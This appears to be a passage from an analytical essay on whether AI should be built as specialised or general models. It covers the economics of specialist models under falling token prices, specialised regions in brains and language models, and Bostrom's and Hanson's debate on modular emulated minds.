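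This arithmetic treats everything a specialist learns as new, but a cardiology model and a tax model both need grammar, general knowledge and some ability to reason. If this common core takes up 80% of each specialist's parameters and training, the 100 specialists hold 100 copies of the same 40-billion-parameter core, plus 10 billion parameters each of their own. That makes 1,040 billion distinct parameters, about twice the capacity of the large model instead of ten times.

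The common core also makes separate training wasteful. If training one 50-billion-parameter model takes one unit of compute, training 100 of them separately takes 100 units. If 80% of each model's training goes into the common core, training the core once and then specialising 100 copies takes 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 20.8 units. The 80% figure is invented, but with any large common core, branching specialists from a shared base takes much less compute than training each one from scratch.

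The square rule also assumes that a small model needs proportionally less text. If a specialist needed as many training tokens as the large model to become useful, its cost would fall only in proportion to its size, and the same budget would buy ten specialists instead of 100.

Small models are usually weaker as well, and the best general models have outscored most specialised medical models on medical tests. Drexler replies that a small model can still handle a task that a larger one has defined for it. He also points out that the strongest models for vision and speech recognition have roughly 2 billion parameters or fewer, and those for robot control about 0.1 billion or fewer. Those models work with images, sound and movement, so they are weak evidence on whether to split a language model into separate legal and medical models.

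The saving in running costs depends on the kind of general model used for comparison. *Orchestrating Intelligence* notes in a footnote that mixtures of experts reduce computation by a constant factor without changing how it grows with size, but that factor can be larger than the tenfold saving at stake. Mistral Large 4, for example, does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense specialist with 50 billion parameters. The specialist still needs far less memory, and its developers could make it sparse too.

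Drexler concedes two difficulties with specialisation that are unrelated to computation. It needs people who know where it makes sense, can select the training data and can recognise bad answers. Those people mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train a model. Specialisation also needs coordination, since something has to choose the right specialised model and give it the relevant context. He thinks developers have kept enlarging general models because "capital proves cheaper than time, knowledge, and human coordination".

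Drexler expects AI assistants to lower both costs by guiding experts through training a model and by managing the finished specialised models. His best example is Biomni, a research system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Only some of the packages contain trained models, so Biomni is better evidence for giving a general model good tools than for training many specialised models. Drexler bases his claim that the industry is moving quickly in this direction on an AI-written summary that he says he did not check.

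Better assistants may not strengthen the case for specialised models overall. An assistant that can help a cardiologist select data and judge answers has probably become better at cardiology itself, which reduces the need for a separate cardiology model.

### The break-even volume

Suppose a specialist costs F to build. Let c_general and c_specialist be the prices of running the general and the specialised model, per million tokens. If both do the job equally well, the specialist pays for itself after

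V = F / (c_general − c_specialist)

million tokens.

For example, a company might spend $2 million to build a specialised model that costs $0.50 per million tokens to run, instead of using a general model that costs $4 per million. It would save $3.50 per million tokens and break even after about 570 billion tokens. That would take about seven months at 1 trillion tokens a year, but 57 years at 10 billion.

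Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* also argues that AI investments in general struggle to break even unless the company can deploy the system widely enough. One hospital may never reach the required volume, but a supplier that sells the same medical model to hundreds of hospitals might.

The break-even volume is very sensitive to the price of the general model, and the comparison should use the cheapest one that does the job acceptably. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models anyone may download and run cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. If such a model could do the job for $1, the break-even volume would rise to 4 trillion tokens. If it cost $0.40, which is 90% below $4, the specialist would be more expensive to run and would never recover its cost. Routing easy requests to cheap general models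 also raises the break-even volume, because it lowers the average price.

Quality can matter more than price. If the specialist's answers are worth an extra q per million tokens, the formula becomes

V = F / (c_general − c_specialist + q).

If q is $1, the example breaks even after about 440 billion tokens. If the specialist makes more mistakes, q is negative, and mistakes that cost $3.50 per million tokens cancel the whole saving. A million tokens might cover several hundred customer enquiries, and one badly handled enquiry could easily cost more than that $3.50.

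F may also recur. When a better base model appears, the developer has to adapt the new model or keep using a specialist built on the old one. A company that spends $2 million a year on adaptation has to process 570 billion tokens a year to break even.

### Falling prices

The calculation so far assumes that prices stay the same. If both prices fall at the same rate, the specialist remains eight times cheaper, but the saving in dollars shrinks. Suppose the company uses V million tokens a year and both prices fall steadily by a factor of k each year. After t years it has saved

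S(t) = V · (c_general − c_specialist) · (1 − k⁻ᵗ) / ln k,

where the prices are those at the start and ln is the natural logarithm. The last bracket never exceeds 1, so total savings can never exceed V · (c_general − c_specialist) / ln k, however long the company waits.

The table applies this to the same example at 1 trillion tokens a year.

| Yearly fall in both prices | Most the company can ever save | Time to recover $2 million |
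|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 7 months |
| 1.7-fold | $6.6 million | 8 months |
| Fivefold | $2.2 million | 19 months |
| Tenfold | $1.5 million | Never |
| 31-fold | $1.0 million | Never |

In this example, the specialised model stops being worthwhile if prices fall more than about 5.75-fold a year. Growing use can offset faster price falls, because if the company's volume doubles every year, a tenfold annual fall in prices has the same effect as a fivefold fall at constant volume.

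Better answers also help a specialised model pay off when token prices fall, because their value need not fall too. If the better answers are worth $1 per million tokens, the company recovers its $2 million in about nine months even if prices fall tenfold a year. Falling prices therefore mainly threaten specialised models whose only advantage is low cost.

Researchers disagree about how fast prices are falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that models used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, it fell about half as fast. The rate also depended on the score. On a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for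 the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower decline. He combined about 21,000 listed prices with a measure of capability based on many benchmarks, and estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). All of the fall came in 2025. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, though his token counts for tasks came from a single measurement, which he also applied to earlier months.

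Part of the gap arises because Gundlach and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods and define capability differently. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so the disagreement isn't close to settled.

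For a company considering a specialist, the relevant rate is how fast prices fall for general models that are just good enough for its task. If the task is simple, the slow decline that Gundlach and colleagues found at the bottom of the range may be the better guide, and at that rate the specialist in the example pays for itself in about eight months. If the task needs abilities that only the best models had last year, prices may fall so fast that the specialist never pays for itself.

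Assuming that both prices fall together also favours the specialist. Zhu found that the listed prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A company that keeps running the same specialist benefits from cheaper chips, but it has to train a new one to benefit from most improvements in model design. If the specialist still costs $0.50 while the price of general models falls fivefold a year, its price advantage disappears after about 15 months, when the company has saved only $1.5 million. With both prices falling fivefold, it would have recovered the full $2 million.

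Companies that always want the best model face rising prices instead. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and reasoned at greater length. Rising prices make a cheap substitute more valuable, but a small specialist is least likely to be good enough on the hardest tasks.

### Why people specialise

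Human economies rely heavily on specialists. In Adam Smith's pin factory, for example, workers divided pin-making into eighteen operations and produced far more than if each had made whole pins. But some of the reasons for human specialisation do not apply to software, so AI may not follow the same pattern.

The most important reason people specialise is that learning takes up a large part of a working life. Suppose two people each have 40 years, and medicine and law each take ten years to learn. If both people learn both subjects, they have 20 years each left to practise, or 40 in total. If each learns only one, they have 30 years each, or 60 in total. Specialising gives them 50% more years of practice, because neither can simply copy what the other has learned.

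A trained model can be copied exactly, so its developer pays once for training in law and medicine, and every copy has both skills. If the training in medicine costs $10 million and customers use 100 trillion tokens, it adds ten cents to the cost of each million tokens. Most of the reason that people specialise therefore does not apply to models, at least widely used ones.

There are still reasons to use specialised models, because extra knowledge takes up memory in a general model and tasks may interfere with one another. Sparse designs reduce some of these problems.

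AI agents that share a job still have to explain things to each other, just as a doctor and a lawyer who share a case do. In both cases, dividing the work further makes sense only as long as the gain from specialisation outweighs the extra effort of coordination. The gain is smaller for AI models because they are easy to copy, so we should expect less division of knowledge among them than among people, unless coordination also becomes much easier, as Drexler expects.

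David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage offers another argument for specialists, but it applies only when something stops the owner from replacing a weaker model with a stronger one. In Ricardo's theory, even a worker who is worse at everything can be useful by doing whatever they are least bad at. Suppose model A, running on one chip, can translate 100 pages an hour or check ten contracts, while model B can translate 60 pages or check two contracts. If each chip can run only its own model, for example because B's chip is in a phone and has too little memory for A, the owner should use B for translation and only A for contracts. But if both chips can run A, the owner can get more of everything by loading A onto both.

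El-Mhamdi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that machines should specialise. They argue that the usual objections to specialised human work do not apply to algorithms, because algorithms do not suffer from poor health, boredom or a lack of meaning. They also argue that specialised components are easier to secure, because engineers can specify exactly what a narrow component should do, test it separately and give it access only to what it needs. For example, researchers have been able to thoroughly study SHA-256, a function that computes digital fingerprints of data, because it does only one thing.

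They show that the drawbacks of human specialisation do not apply to machines, but they do not ask whether its main benefit, the saving in learning time, does. Ngo's point about shared faculties also counts against their argument, since separate models would have to duplicate those faculties.

Security is a stronger reason to specialise, but it does not always require a specialised network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count a system as specialised if it offers few services to outside users, however complex it is inside. By that definition, a translation service that runs on a huge general model is specialised. A company can restrict the service's permissions and test its translations without training a new model. The service would still inherit the general model's weaknesses, such as poisoned training data or the many ways users can manipulate a model with long inputs. A network trained on narrow,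 carefully checked data could avoid more of these weaknesses, so security may justify training a specialist when price alone does not.

### What companies buy

Demirer and colleagues studied how companies use models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. In any given month, more than half of firms used only one model. The share that used several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave more than 90% of their work to one model. The researchers interpret this as experimentation, not a lasting division of work among models.

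The market as a whole uses a wider range of models than individual customers do. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that no single model dominates across all uses. In the earlier paper, programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play were dominated by considerably weaker models, which were well below the best available even at the 90th percentile of use. We would expect this if companies pay only for as much ability as a task needs. But a weaker model is not necessarily a specialist, since many cheap models are smaller general ones.

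Lower prices alone do not seem to persuade most customers to switch models. Models that anyone can download stayed below 30% of token usage on OpenRouter, although they cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores. Specialised models that compete mainly on price could meet the same reluctance.

These data have important gaps. They cover models that companies rent over the internet, so they leave out most of the models that companies train or fine-tune for themselves. We expect many of those to be specialists. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent use. Azure hosted only some developers' models during the study, so a firm that also bought access elsewhere would seem to rely on one model more than it did. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models.

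Companies also seem to use falling prices to buy better models. The newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes the journal version's finding that the median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. This creates a further risk for specialised models, because one that matches the general model a company uses today may be worse than what its competitors use a year later for the same money.

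## Specialised regions in brains and in trained networks

The human brain is the best-known example of a general intelligence with specialised parts. Its usefulness for predicting how AI will develop depends on why those parts exist. If they exist because wiring and running biological tissue takes a lot of resources, computers may not need them. But trained networks should develop similar divisions if the cause is that recognising faces and parsing sentences require different computations. Researchers can test this because artificial networks now do many of the same tasks without the brain's biological constraints.

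### Evidence from brains

Brain imaging shows which regions become more active when a person does a task. Han and colleagues cite imaging studies that found regions selective for faces, places, speech sounds and music. A group of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words and responds only weakly to arithmetic. Other networks become active when people think about what someone else believes or how objects will move.

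A region may be active during a task without being necessary for it, so injuries provide stronger evidence. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the language areas. These patients had serious problems with language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other people's beliefs remained largely intact.

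Neuroscientists also look for the reverse pattern, where damage elsewhere harms reasoning but spares language. Béna and Goodman warn that even finding both patterns can mislead if each study examines only one injury at a time. For example, if either of two regions can do a job, damage to one has no visible effect, so neither seems to matter.

Brain regions also appear less separate and less fixed than a map of them suggests. Dense connections link regions across the brain. One network becomes more active during many kinds of hard tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code, so the brain reuses it instead of keeping a separate region for each. In people who have been blind since early childhood, areas that normally process vision can respond to Braille and speech. Han and colleagues add that some people process language mainly on the right with no apparent disadvantage, and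 that children who lose a whole hemisphere to surgery can develop near-normal abilities.

These cases are evidence against the idea that each piece of brain tissue can serve only one function. They are weaker evidence against specialisation, because an area that takes on a new function can still specialise in it. Nearly all healthy adult brains also have the same broad divisions. The regions are therefore functionally specialised, but it is less clear that they are modules, because they are densely connected.

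### Wiring, energy and the tasks themselves

One explanation for these regions is wiring economy. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so placing cells that exchange many signals close together saves both. Suppose two groups of 1,000 cells do different jobs, and each cell sends 100 connections to others in its own group. If the groups are mixed together and the average connection is 20 millimetres long, they need 4 kilometres of fibre. If each group has its own patch and the average falls to 2 millimetres, they need 400 metres.

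Rearranging the cells in this way changes the network's layout but not what it computes, apart from delays. Wiring economy therefore explains why similar cells sit together better than it explains why they have separate functions. It can also affect function if it limits connections between groups, as in the simulations by Clune and colleagues. But the brain also has long fibres between distant regions, presumably because they let those regions work together, so wiring economy cannot be the only factor.

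A related explanation is that specialisation saves energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and it uses less when fewer cells are active. Giving each kind of task its own cells is one way to keep most cells inactive.

The main alternative is that the tasks themselves favour separation. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel. A reader may have to rule out suspects, infer motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through a window, while also parsing the sentence. If the same neurons represent all of this at once, the signals can become confused. Sharing neurons can also cause interference during learning.

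Ordinary language models are a test of these explanations because their neurons have no physical positions and training does not penalise active neurons. If these models still develop specialised parts, specialisation does not require short wiring or low energy use, although both may still have shaped the brain.

### Networks that learn faces and objects

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this test with image-recognition networks. *A tale of two lexica*, a study of how networks represent words, reports that Dobs and colleagues trained one network on faces and another with the same architecture on objects. Each network did worse than the other on the task it was not trained for, which suggests that the two tasks need different features. The researchers also trained networks on both tasks, and Han and colleagues report that these networks separated into two subnetworks,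 one for each task, without being instructed to.

Networks can develop specialised units even if their training pictures have no labels marking which ones contain faces. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports face-selective units in such a network. One of its methods picks units that respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other images.

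The researchers then silenced these units. Recognition of a category tended to worsen more when the units had responded more strongly to it, with a correlation of −0.61. Silencing the face units in the first five layers also weakened the sixth layer's response to faces much more than its response to other images. The units in different layers therefore seem to work together.

Tests like these are necessary because selective responses can appear without any learning. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in networks whose connections are still random. A unit that responds to faces may therefore not be part of a face-recognition system.

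### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues searched for a language network in 18 language models by adapting the test neuroscientists use to find one in people. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, and recorded the activity of every unit in each layer's output. They selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains about 1,300.

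In ten models, researchers compared removing language units with removing the same number of units at random. After random removals, the models still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" or something close to it. After losing the top 1% of language units, they produced nonsense such as "foxfool foolfool". Removing only 0.125% of the units lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

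The selected units behaved like the brain's language areas in other ways. They responded most to normal sentences, less to scrambled words and to nonsense sentences with English grammar, and least to scrambled nonsense. They also responded more to sentences than to equations and computer code.

The same approach worked less well for reasoning. To find units for demanding tasks, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic. If these units formed a reasoning network, removing them should have hurt performance most on harder problems, but this pattern was clear in only three of ten models. To find units for thinking about other minds, they compared activity on stories about people's false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Removing these units had a specific effect in only four models.

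The test may partly explain these weaker results. It used only ten stories of each kind and a single benchmark for each ability, and the largest models had 13 billion parameters. Han and colleagues later found clearer divisions in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer instead of by how active they were. On average, two tasks in the same field shared 12.9% of their most important neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different fields. The table shows the effect of disrupting those neurons.

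| Field whose neurons were disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that field (%) | Fall in accuracy in other fields (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Even in these larger models, disrupting the neurons for one social task had a fairly small effect on other social tasks.

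The two studies also reached different results on whether models can still reason after losing language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that their models could no longer do any task presented in words, because they could not understand the question. This made the models unlike the patients with language damage. Han and colleagues' models made grammatical errors but could still reason. The choice of units may explain the difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units from the vectors that pass between layers, and every later layer depends on those vectors. Han and colleagues disrupted neurons inside the layers, and had selected those neurons using narrow contrasts, such as "the key is" versus "the keys are".

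### How close the resemblance is

Han and colleagues argue that the similar divisions in brains and language models reflect a general principle of intelligent systems. They compare the similarity to wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. But language models are less independent of human brains than bat wings are of bird wings, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Tasks in one field also share vocabulary. Stories about emotions mention people and feelings, for example, so a model could use similar neurons for them without doing any social reasoning.

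The researchers checked this with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Tests that controlled for similar wording also supported the main result. The divisions therefore seem to depend at least partly on the computations and not only on the topics.

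The resemblance is in function and does not extend to layout. A brain's language areas occupy particular patches of tissue, while the neurons for the four fields in a language model mostly share the same middle and late layers. Reordering the neurons within a layer does not change the model's answers, so researchers who want to compare layouts have to give neurons positions and penalise long connections, as in the spatial networks described earlier.

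Even the match in function is partly assumed. Researchers have not tested many of the 46 tasks in brain scanners, so Han and colleagues assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what the networks generally do.

### Learning the same function twice

A modular network would ideally keep different functions in separate parts and reuse the same part whenever a function recurs. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* tested both properties. The researchers trained a network and froze its weights, then trained a mask, which keeps or deletes each weight, to delete as many as possible while preserving one function. The remaining weights show which part of the network that function depends on.

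In the first experiment, networks learned to add and multiply numbers using the same inputs and outputs. The masks showed some separation, mainly in the middle layers, so the networks tended to specialise.

In the second experiment, networks had to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. They could have used one adder for both, but they learned addition twice. When the researchers removed all the weights that an ordinary feed-forward network needed for the first pair, its accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, but its accuracy on the second pair was still 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, accuracy was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. The results were similar when the researchers presented the pairs one at a time, which should have made it easier to share one adder.

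Whether tasks shared weights therefore depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on what the network had to do with them. The researchers suggest that reusing an adder is difficult because the network has to carry the numbers to it and the answer back, using the same kind of weights that do the addition. Learning a second adder may be easier, but it wastes capacity and training data because practice on one pair doesn't help with the other.

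Networks had a similar problem in the paper's language tasks. They learned separate weights for particular combinations of commands, even when the same rules governed all the combinations. Specialised parts therefore do not guarantee that a network can recombine what it has learned.

More recent language models do reuse some functions. In Han and colleagues' experiments, arithmetic problems written in digits and in words relied on many of the same neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also found reuse across grammatical rules. There is more reason for reuse in large models, since they learn far more functions and need each of them in many contexts. But none of these studies repeats the double-addition test on a current model, so we cannot tell how much duplication remains.

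### A shared workspace

Specialised parts also need a way to exchange results. Global workspace theory is one account of how they do this in the brain. It holds that many specialised processors work in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available to all of them. A person can then report that information and use it for deliberate reasoning.

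Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with information that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its vector would affect the model's later output, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J. For a vector h in that layer, the model's tokens receive the scores

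W · J · h,

where W is the part of the model that turns its final vector into a score for every token. (The researchers also rescale J · h before applying W.) A high score means that the vector tends to make the model say that token now or later, even if it never does so in the current answer. A few dozen such tokens are usually enough to describe what the researchers call the J-space part of a vector.

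In one test, the researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

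Unlike the networks that learned addition twice, the model often uses one representation for several jobs. Replacing its representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

Many other abilities do not depend on the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". Asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest workspace components reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero at the highest setting, while results on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgements hardly changed. Mathematics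 suffered less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held the intermediate results.

The workspace spans from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. It usually holds about 25 active components and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity beyond what random components would explain. Its influence is large for its size. When the researchers told the model to think of something in a category and then swapped only the workspace part of the concept, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything outside the workspace, which made up about 93% of the concept's variation.

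The method selects components by their effect on words, so the link to speech is partly built in, and the effects on reasoning are more informative. The method can also miss concepts that do not correspond to a single token. The experiments cover Anthropic's own models, although *J-Space*, an outside guide to the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the whole architecture that the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience. They found no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace. In the brain, signals loop back to the processors, whereas while the model processes a token, they pass only from earlier layers to later ones. Their evidence therefore supports the existence of a common interface inside the network, but does not show that it connects separate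 modules.

### Building the regions in

Developers can also impose brain-like divisions on a network. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) copied every layer of a small language model four times. They intended the copies to specialise in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, a division modelled on four networks in the brain. A gate sends each token to one copy in each layer.

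To start the specialisation, the researchers used 3,055 worked examples in which another AI model had labelled each sentence with one of the four functions. They trained each copy on the sentences for its function, then trained the gate, and finally trained the whole network on about 939,000 general examples without labels. The specialisation largely remained after this last stage. The gate sent most mathematics to the logic expert and most text about emotions to the social expert, while early layers relied mainly on the language expert.

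The researchers compared this design with an ordinary network and with a four-expert network that had received its first sentences at random. The table gives average scores on six tests.

| Starting model | Ordinary network | Four experts, random start | Four experts, brain-like start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 37.7 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 | 33.6 | 36.3 |

The brain-like division was better than a random one, but it beat the ordinary network by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. The Llama version did worse than the ordinary network on four of the six tests, and its average was higher only because of the other two. The four-expert networks also have about four times as many parameters in their layers, although they use a similar number for each token. On medical tests, the average gain was only 0.3 points for both starting models. A later poster on *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*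 says only that the design "outperforms or matches" comparable networks.

The division has clearer benefits for interpretation and control. Developers can see which expert handles each token and change the style of an answer by switching an expert off. When the researchers removed the expert that seemed least relevant to each test, average scores rose to 39.2 and 37.4. However, they chose that expert by intuition, and a deployed system would need a way to choose one for every request.

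AlKhamissi and colleagues took the tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks and applied them to the experts named after those networks. The tests identified the language and logic experts but not the social one, and the researchers suggest that the set of test stories was too small. Labels based on brain networks can therefore produce useful divisions, but the experiment did not compare these with another meaningful way of dividing the work, so it does not show that they are the best ones for a language model.

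## Whether human-like modules would survive redesign

Designers who copy the brain's divisions are also free to change them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson each asked whether human-like minds would stay competitive once engineers could edit them, and reached nearly opposite answers. Both start from ems, hypothetical emulations of particular human brains on artificial hardware. Much of their disagreement is about how much a mind gains from parts that fit one another closely. Nobody has built an em, but trained networks provide some evidence on that question.

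### A market in mental modules

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes a future in which ems gradually stop being complete minds:

1. Engineers scan human brains in enough detail to run them as ems, and some ems make many copies of themselves.
2. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate single mental modules and connect them to modules from other minds.
3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they are more productive, and the pressure to conform grows. If several standards exist, some modules specialise in translating between them.
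4. Ems stop maintaining abilities that they can buy. An em might rent arithmetic to do its accounts, hire a language module to phrase its thoughts, and let an executive module run its personal life.
5. Ems that keep all their abilities are like people who grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient, and the others outcompete them.

Bostrom suggests that human-like minds may be the best design only under the limits of biological neurons, so the human grouping of abilities could lose its advantage on artificial hardware. Engineers could copy modules at will, send large amounts of information between minds and build architectures that neurons can't support. The most competitive designs might be single modules, vast colonies of them, or systems as complex as a human mind but organised differently.

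Self-sufficient ems could lose this competition without dying out. Suppose half of all ems outsource and grow in number by 10% a month, while the self-sufficient half grow by 9%. After 100 months the self-sufficient ems make up 29% of the population, and after 500 months about 1%, although there are more of them than ever. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the ems that outsource would control nearly all the resources.

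Bostrom raises the main objection himself. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit a particular executive module. Standardisation would then fail, and the most efficient bundle of abilities could be roughly the human one. He sees no strong reason to be confident of this. He also doesn't predict that the scenario will happen. He argues only that we can't assume evolution will keep producing things we value.

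The outcome matters to Bostrom because efficient modules might have no experiences. We value companies and states only as far as they serve people, and a surgeon who removes a diseased module from a brain does not wrong the module. A rich and technically advanced economy could consist entirely of modules without experiences, which Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society". He thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to machines as such.

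Even if trade replaced human-like minds with colonies of modules, those colonies might be conscious. This question is separate from the economic argument, and Bostrom suggests only that the colonies might not be conscious. If global workspace theory is the right account of consciousness, for example, the answer could depend on whether a colony shares information widely among its modules.

If the scenario turned out to be the default, Bostrom would tax outsourcing and subsidise human-like minds. He prefers this to a ban because it would let outsourcing continue where it was most productive. Countries without the tax would outgrow one that had it, so he concludes that only a single worldwide authority could keep the policy up for long.

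### Brains as tangled packages

Hanson doubts that brains can be separated into parts so easily. His Overcoming Bias blog post *How Does Brain Code Differ?* treats the contents of a brain as code and compares it with the code that programmers write. It looks at both modularity and abstraction, which replaces many similar pieces of code with fewer, more general ones.

Programmers have plenty of storage, so when they need a new function, they usually write new code and limit its connections to the old. The result is modular but not very well organised, and it "rots", becoming more fragile with each change until someone rewrites it. Evolution could not start from scratch. Brains use scarce space and energy, and their software is inseparable from their hardware, so a new ability required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more efficient way to represent what was already there. Hanson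 argues that, over a very long time, this produced code that is better integrated and more abstract than programmers' code, but less modular.

Hanson argues that even a simple job takes up a whole brain, so written software is cheaper for small, self-contained tasks. He thinks brains do better at tasks that depend on many other tasks, such as law, planning and management. He therefore expects human-like minds to do the broad, interconnected work and written software to handle the details.

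He expects this to last because parts that have adapted to one another become entrenched, and a competitor has to replace them all at once. *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?* gives the example of the biological cell. Each cell in a large animal still has its own outer barrier, sensors and machinery to make almost everything it needs, as if it lived alone. A large body might work better without this duplication, but evolution would have had to search for such a design almost from scratch. Instead, it has built large organisms from small cells for half a billion years. Future organisations might likewise use human-like minds as their cells.

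A commenter on the post disputes the comparison, arguing that people, unlike evolution, can set resources aside to explore new designs. The commenter expects the world economy to produce far more in the next century than in all of history, so even a small share of today's effort could soon match the designs of the past. The commenter agrees that engineers will at first want to borrow as much from biology as they can. The objection shows that designers may have more resources than evolution had, but it leaves open how many designs they would need to try.

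Employers might also change ems by removing parts. A commenter on Hanson's post *Can Human-Like Software Win?* imagines a helpline em that no longer cares about status, so callers could swear at it without offending it. Every circuit removed would save computing power. Enough of these cuts could leave very little of the original person, even without a market in modules. Hanson expects only modest changes, because nobody would understand such a tangled system well enough to edit it freely.

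The two arguments rest on different assumptions about whether brains can be divided into separable parts. Rafal Smigrodzki, in a 2016 mailing-list debate with Hanson, argued that they can, pointing out that an implant with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, replied that this one fact does not make brains more modular than most software. The example also involves only motor output, and a command to move an arm is probably easier to separate from the rest of the brain than the reasoning behind it is.

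Bostrom's scenario could still happen even if brains can't be separated into modules, though. An em could use ordinary software for arithmetic, as people already use calculators, and leave its own arithmetic ability unused.

### When to buy an ability

Bostrom refers readers to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if people can buy what they need on the market. Coase answered that using the market has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. A firm does a job itself when organising the work internally costs less than buying it.

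The same comparison applies to a mind. Suppose a job costs m to do internally and p to buy, and requires n exchanges with the supplier at a cost of t each. The mind should buy if

p + n·t < m.

Suppose keeping an ability costs 100 (m), while buying it costs 20 (p) plus 2 for each exchange (t). Preparing yearly accounts might take five exchanges, so buying would cost 30 and the mind should buy. Choosing words during a conversation might take 1,000 exchanges, so buying would cost 2,020 and the mind should keep that ability. But if better links reduced the cost of an exchange to 0.02, buying it would cost only 40, and the mind should buy that ability too.

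Bostrom's scenario therefore requires exchanges to become very easy, and Hanson's tangled tasks are the ones that need a great many exchanges. Faster links may not be enough, because the supplier also has to interpret what it receives. Bostrom raised this difficulty about modules that must fit one another.

Coase's question is about who does the work, which is different from whether the parts are still human. Since software is easy to copy, an em could install a standard arithmetic module instead of renting one. This would avoid the costs of trading, although the module would still have to fit the rest of the mind. The em would still lose its human arithmetic, so the human grouping of abilities could break up even if ems traded very little.

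### A third kind of code

Language models fit neither side of Hanson's comparison. They are integrated and general, and developers train them rather than writing them line by line or copying them from a brain.

In 2017, Hanson polled his Twitter followers about the software of the distant future. Only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds, while most expected it to lose to entirely new kinds. Hanson objected that they had no specific reasons for this, and that a new kind of software would start with less past investment. Language models are arguably a new kind, so his followers' vague expectation has held up well so far.

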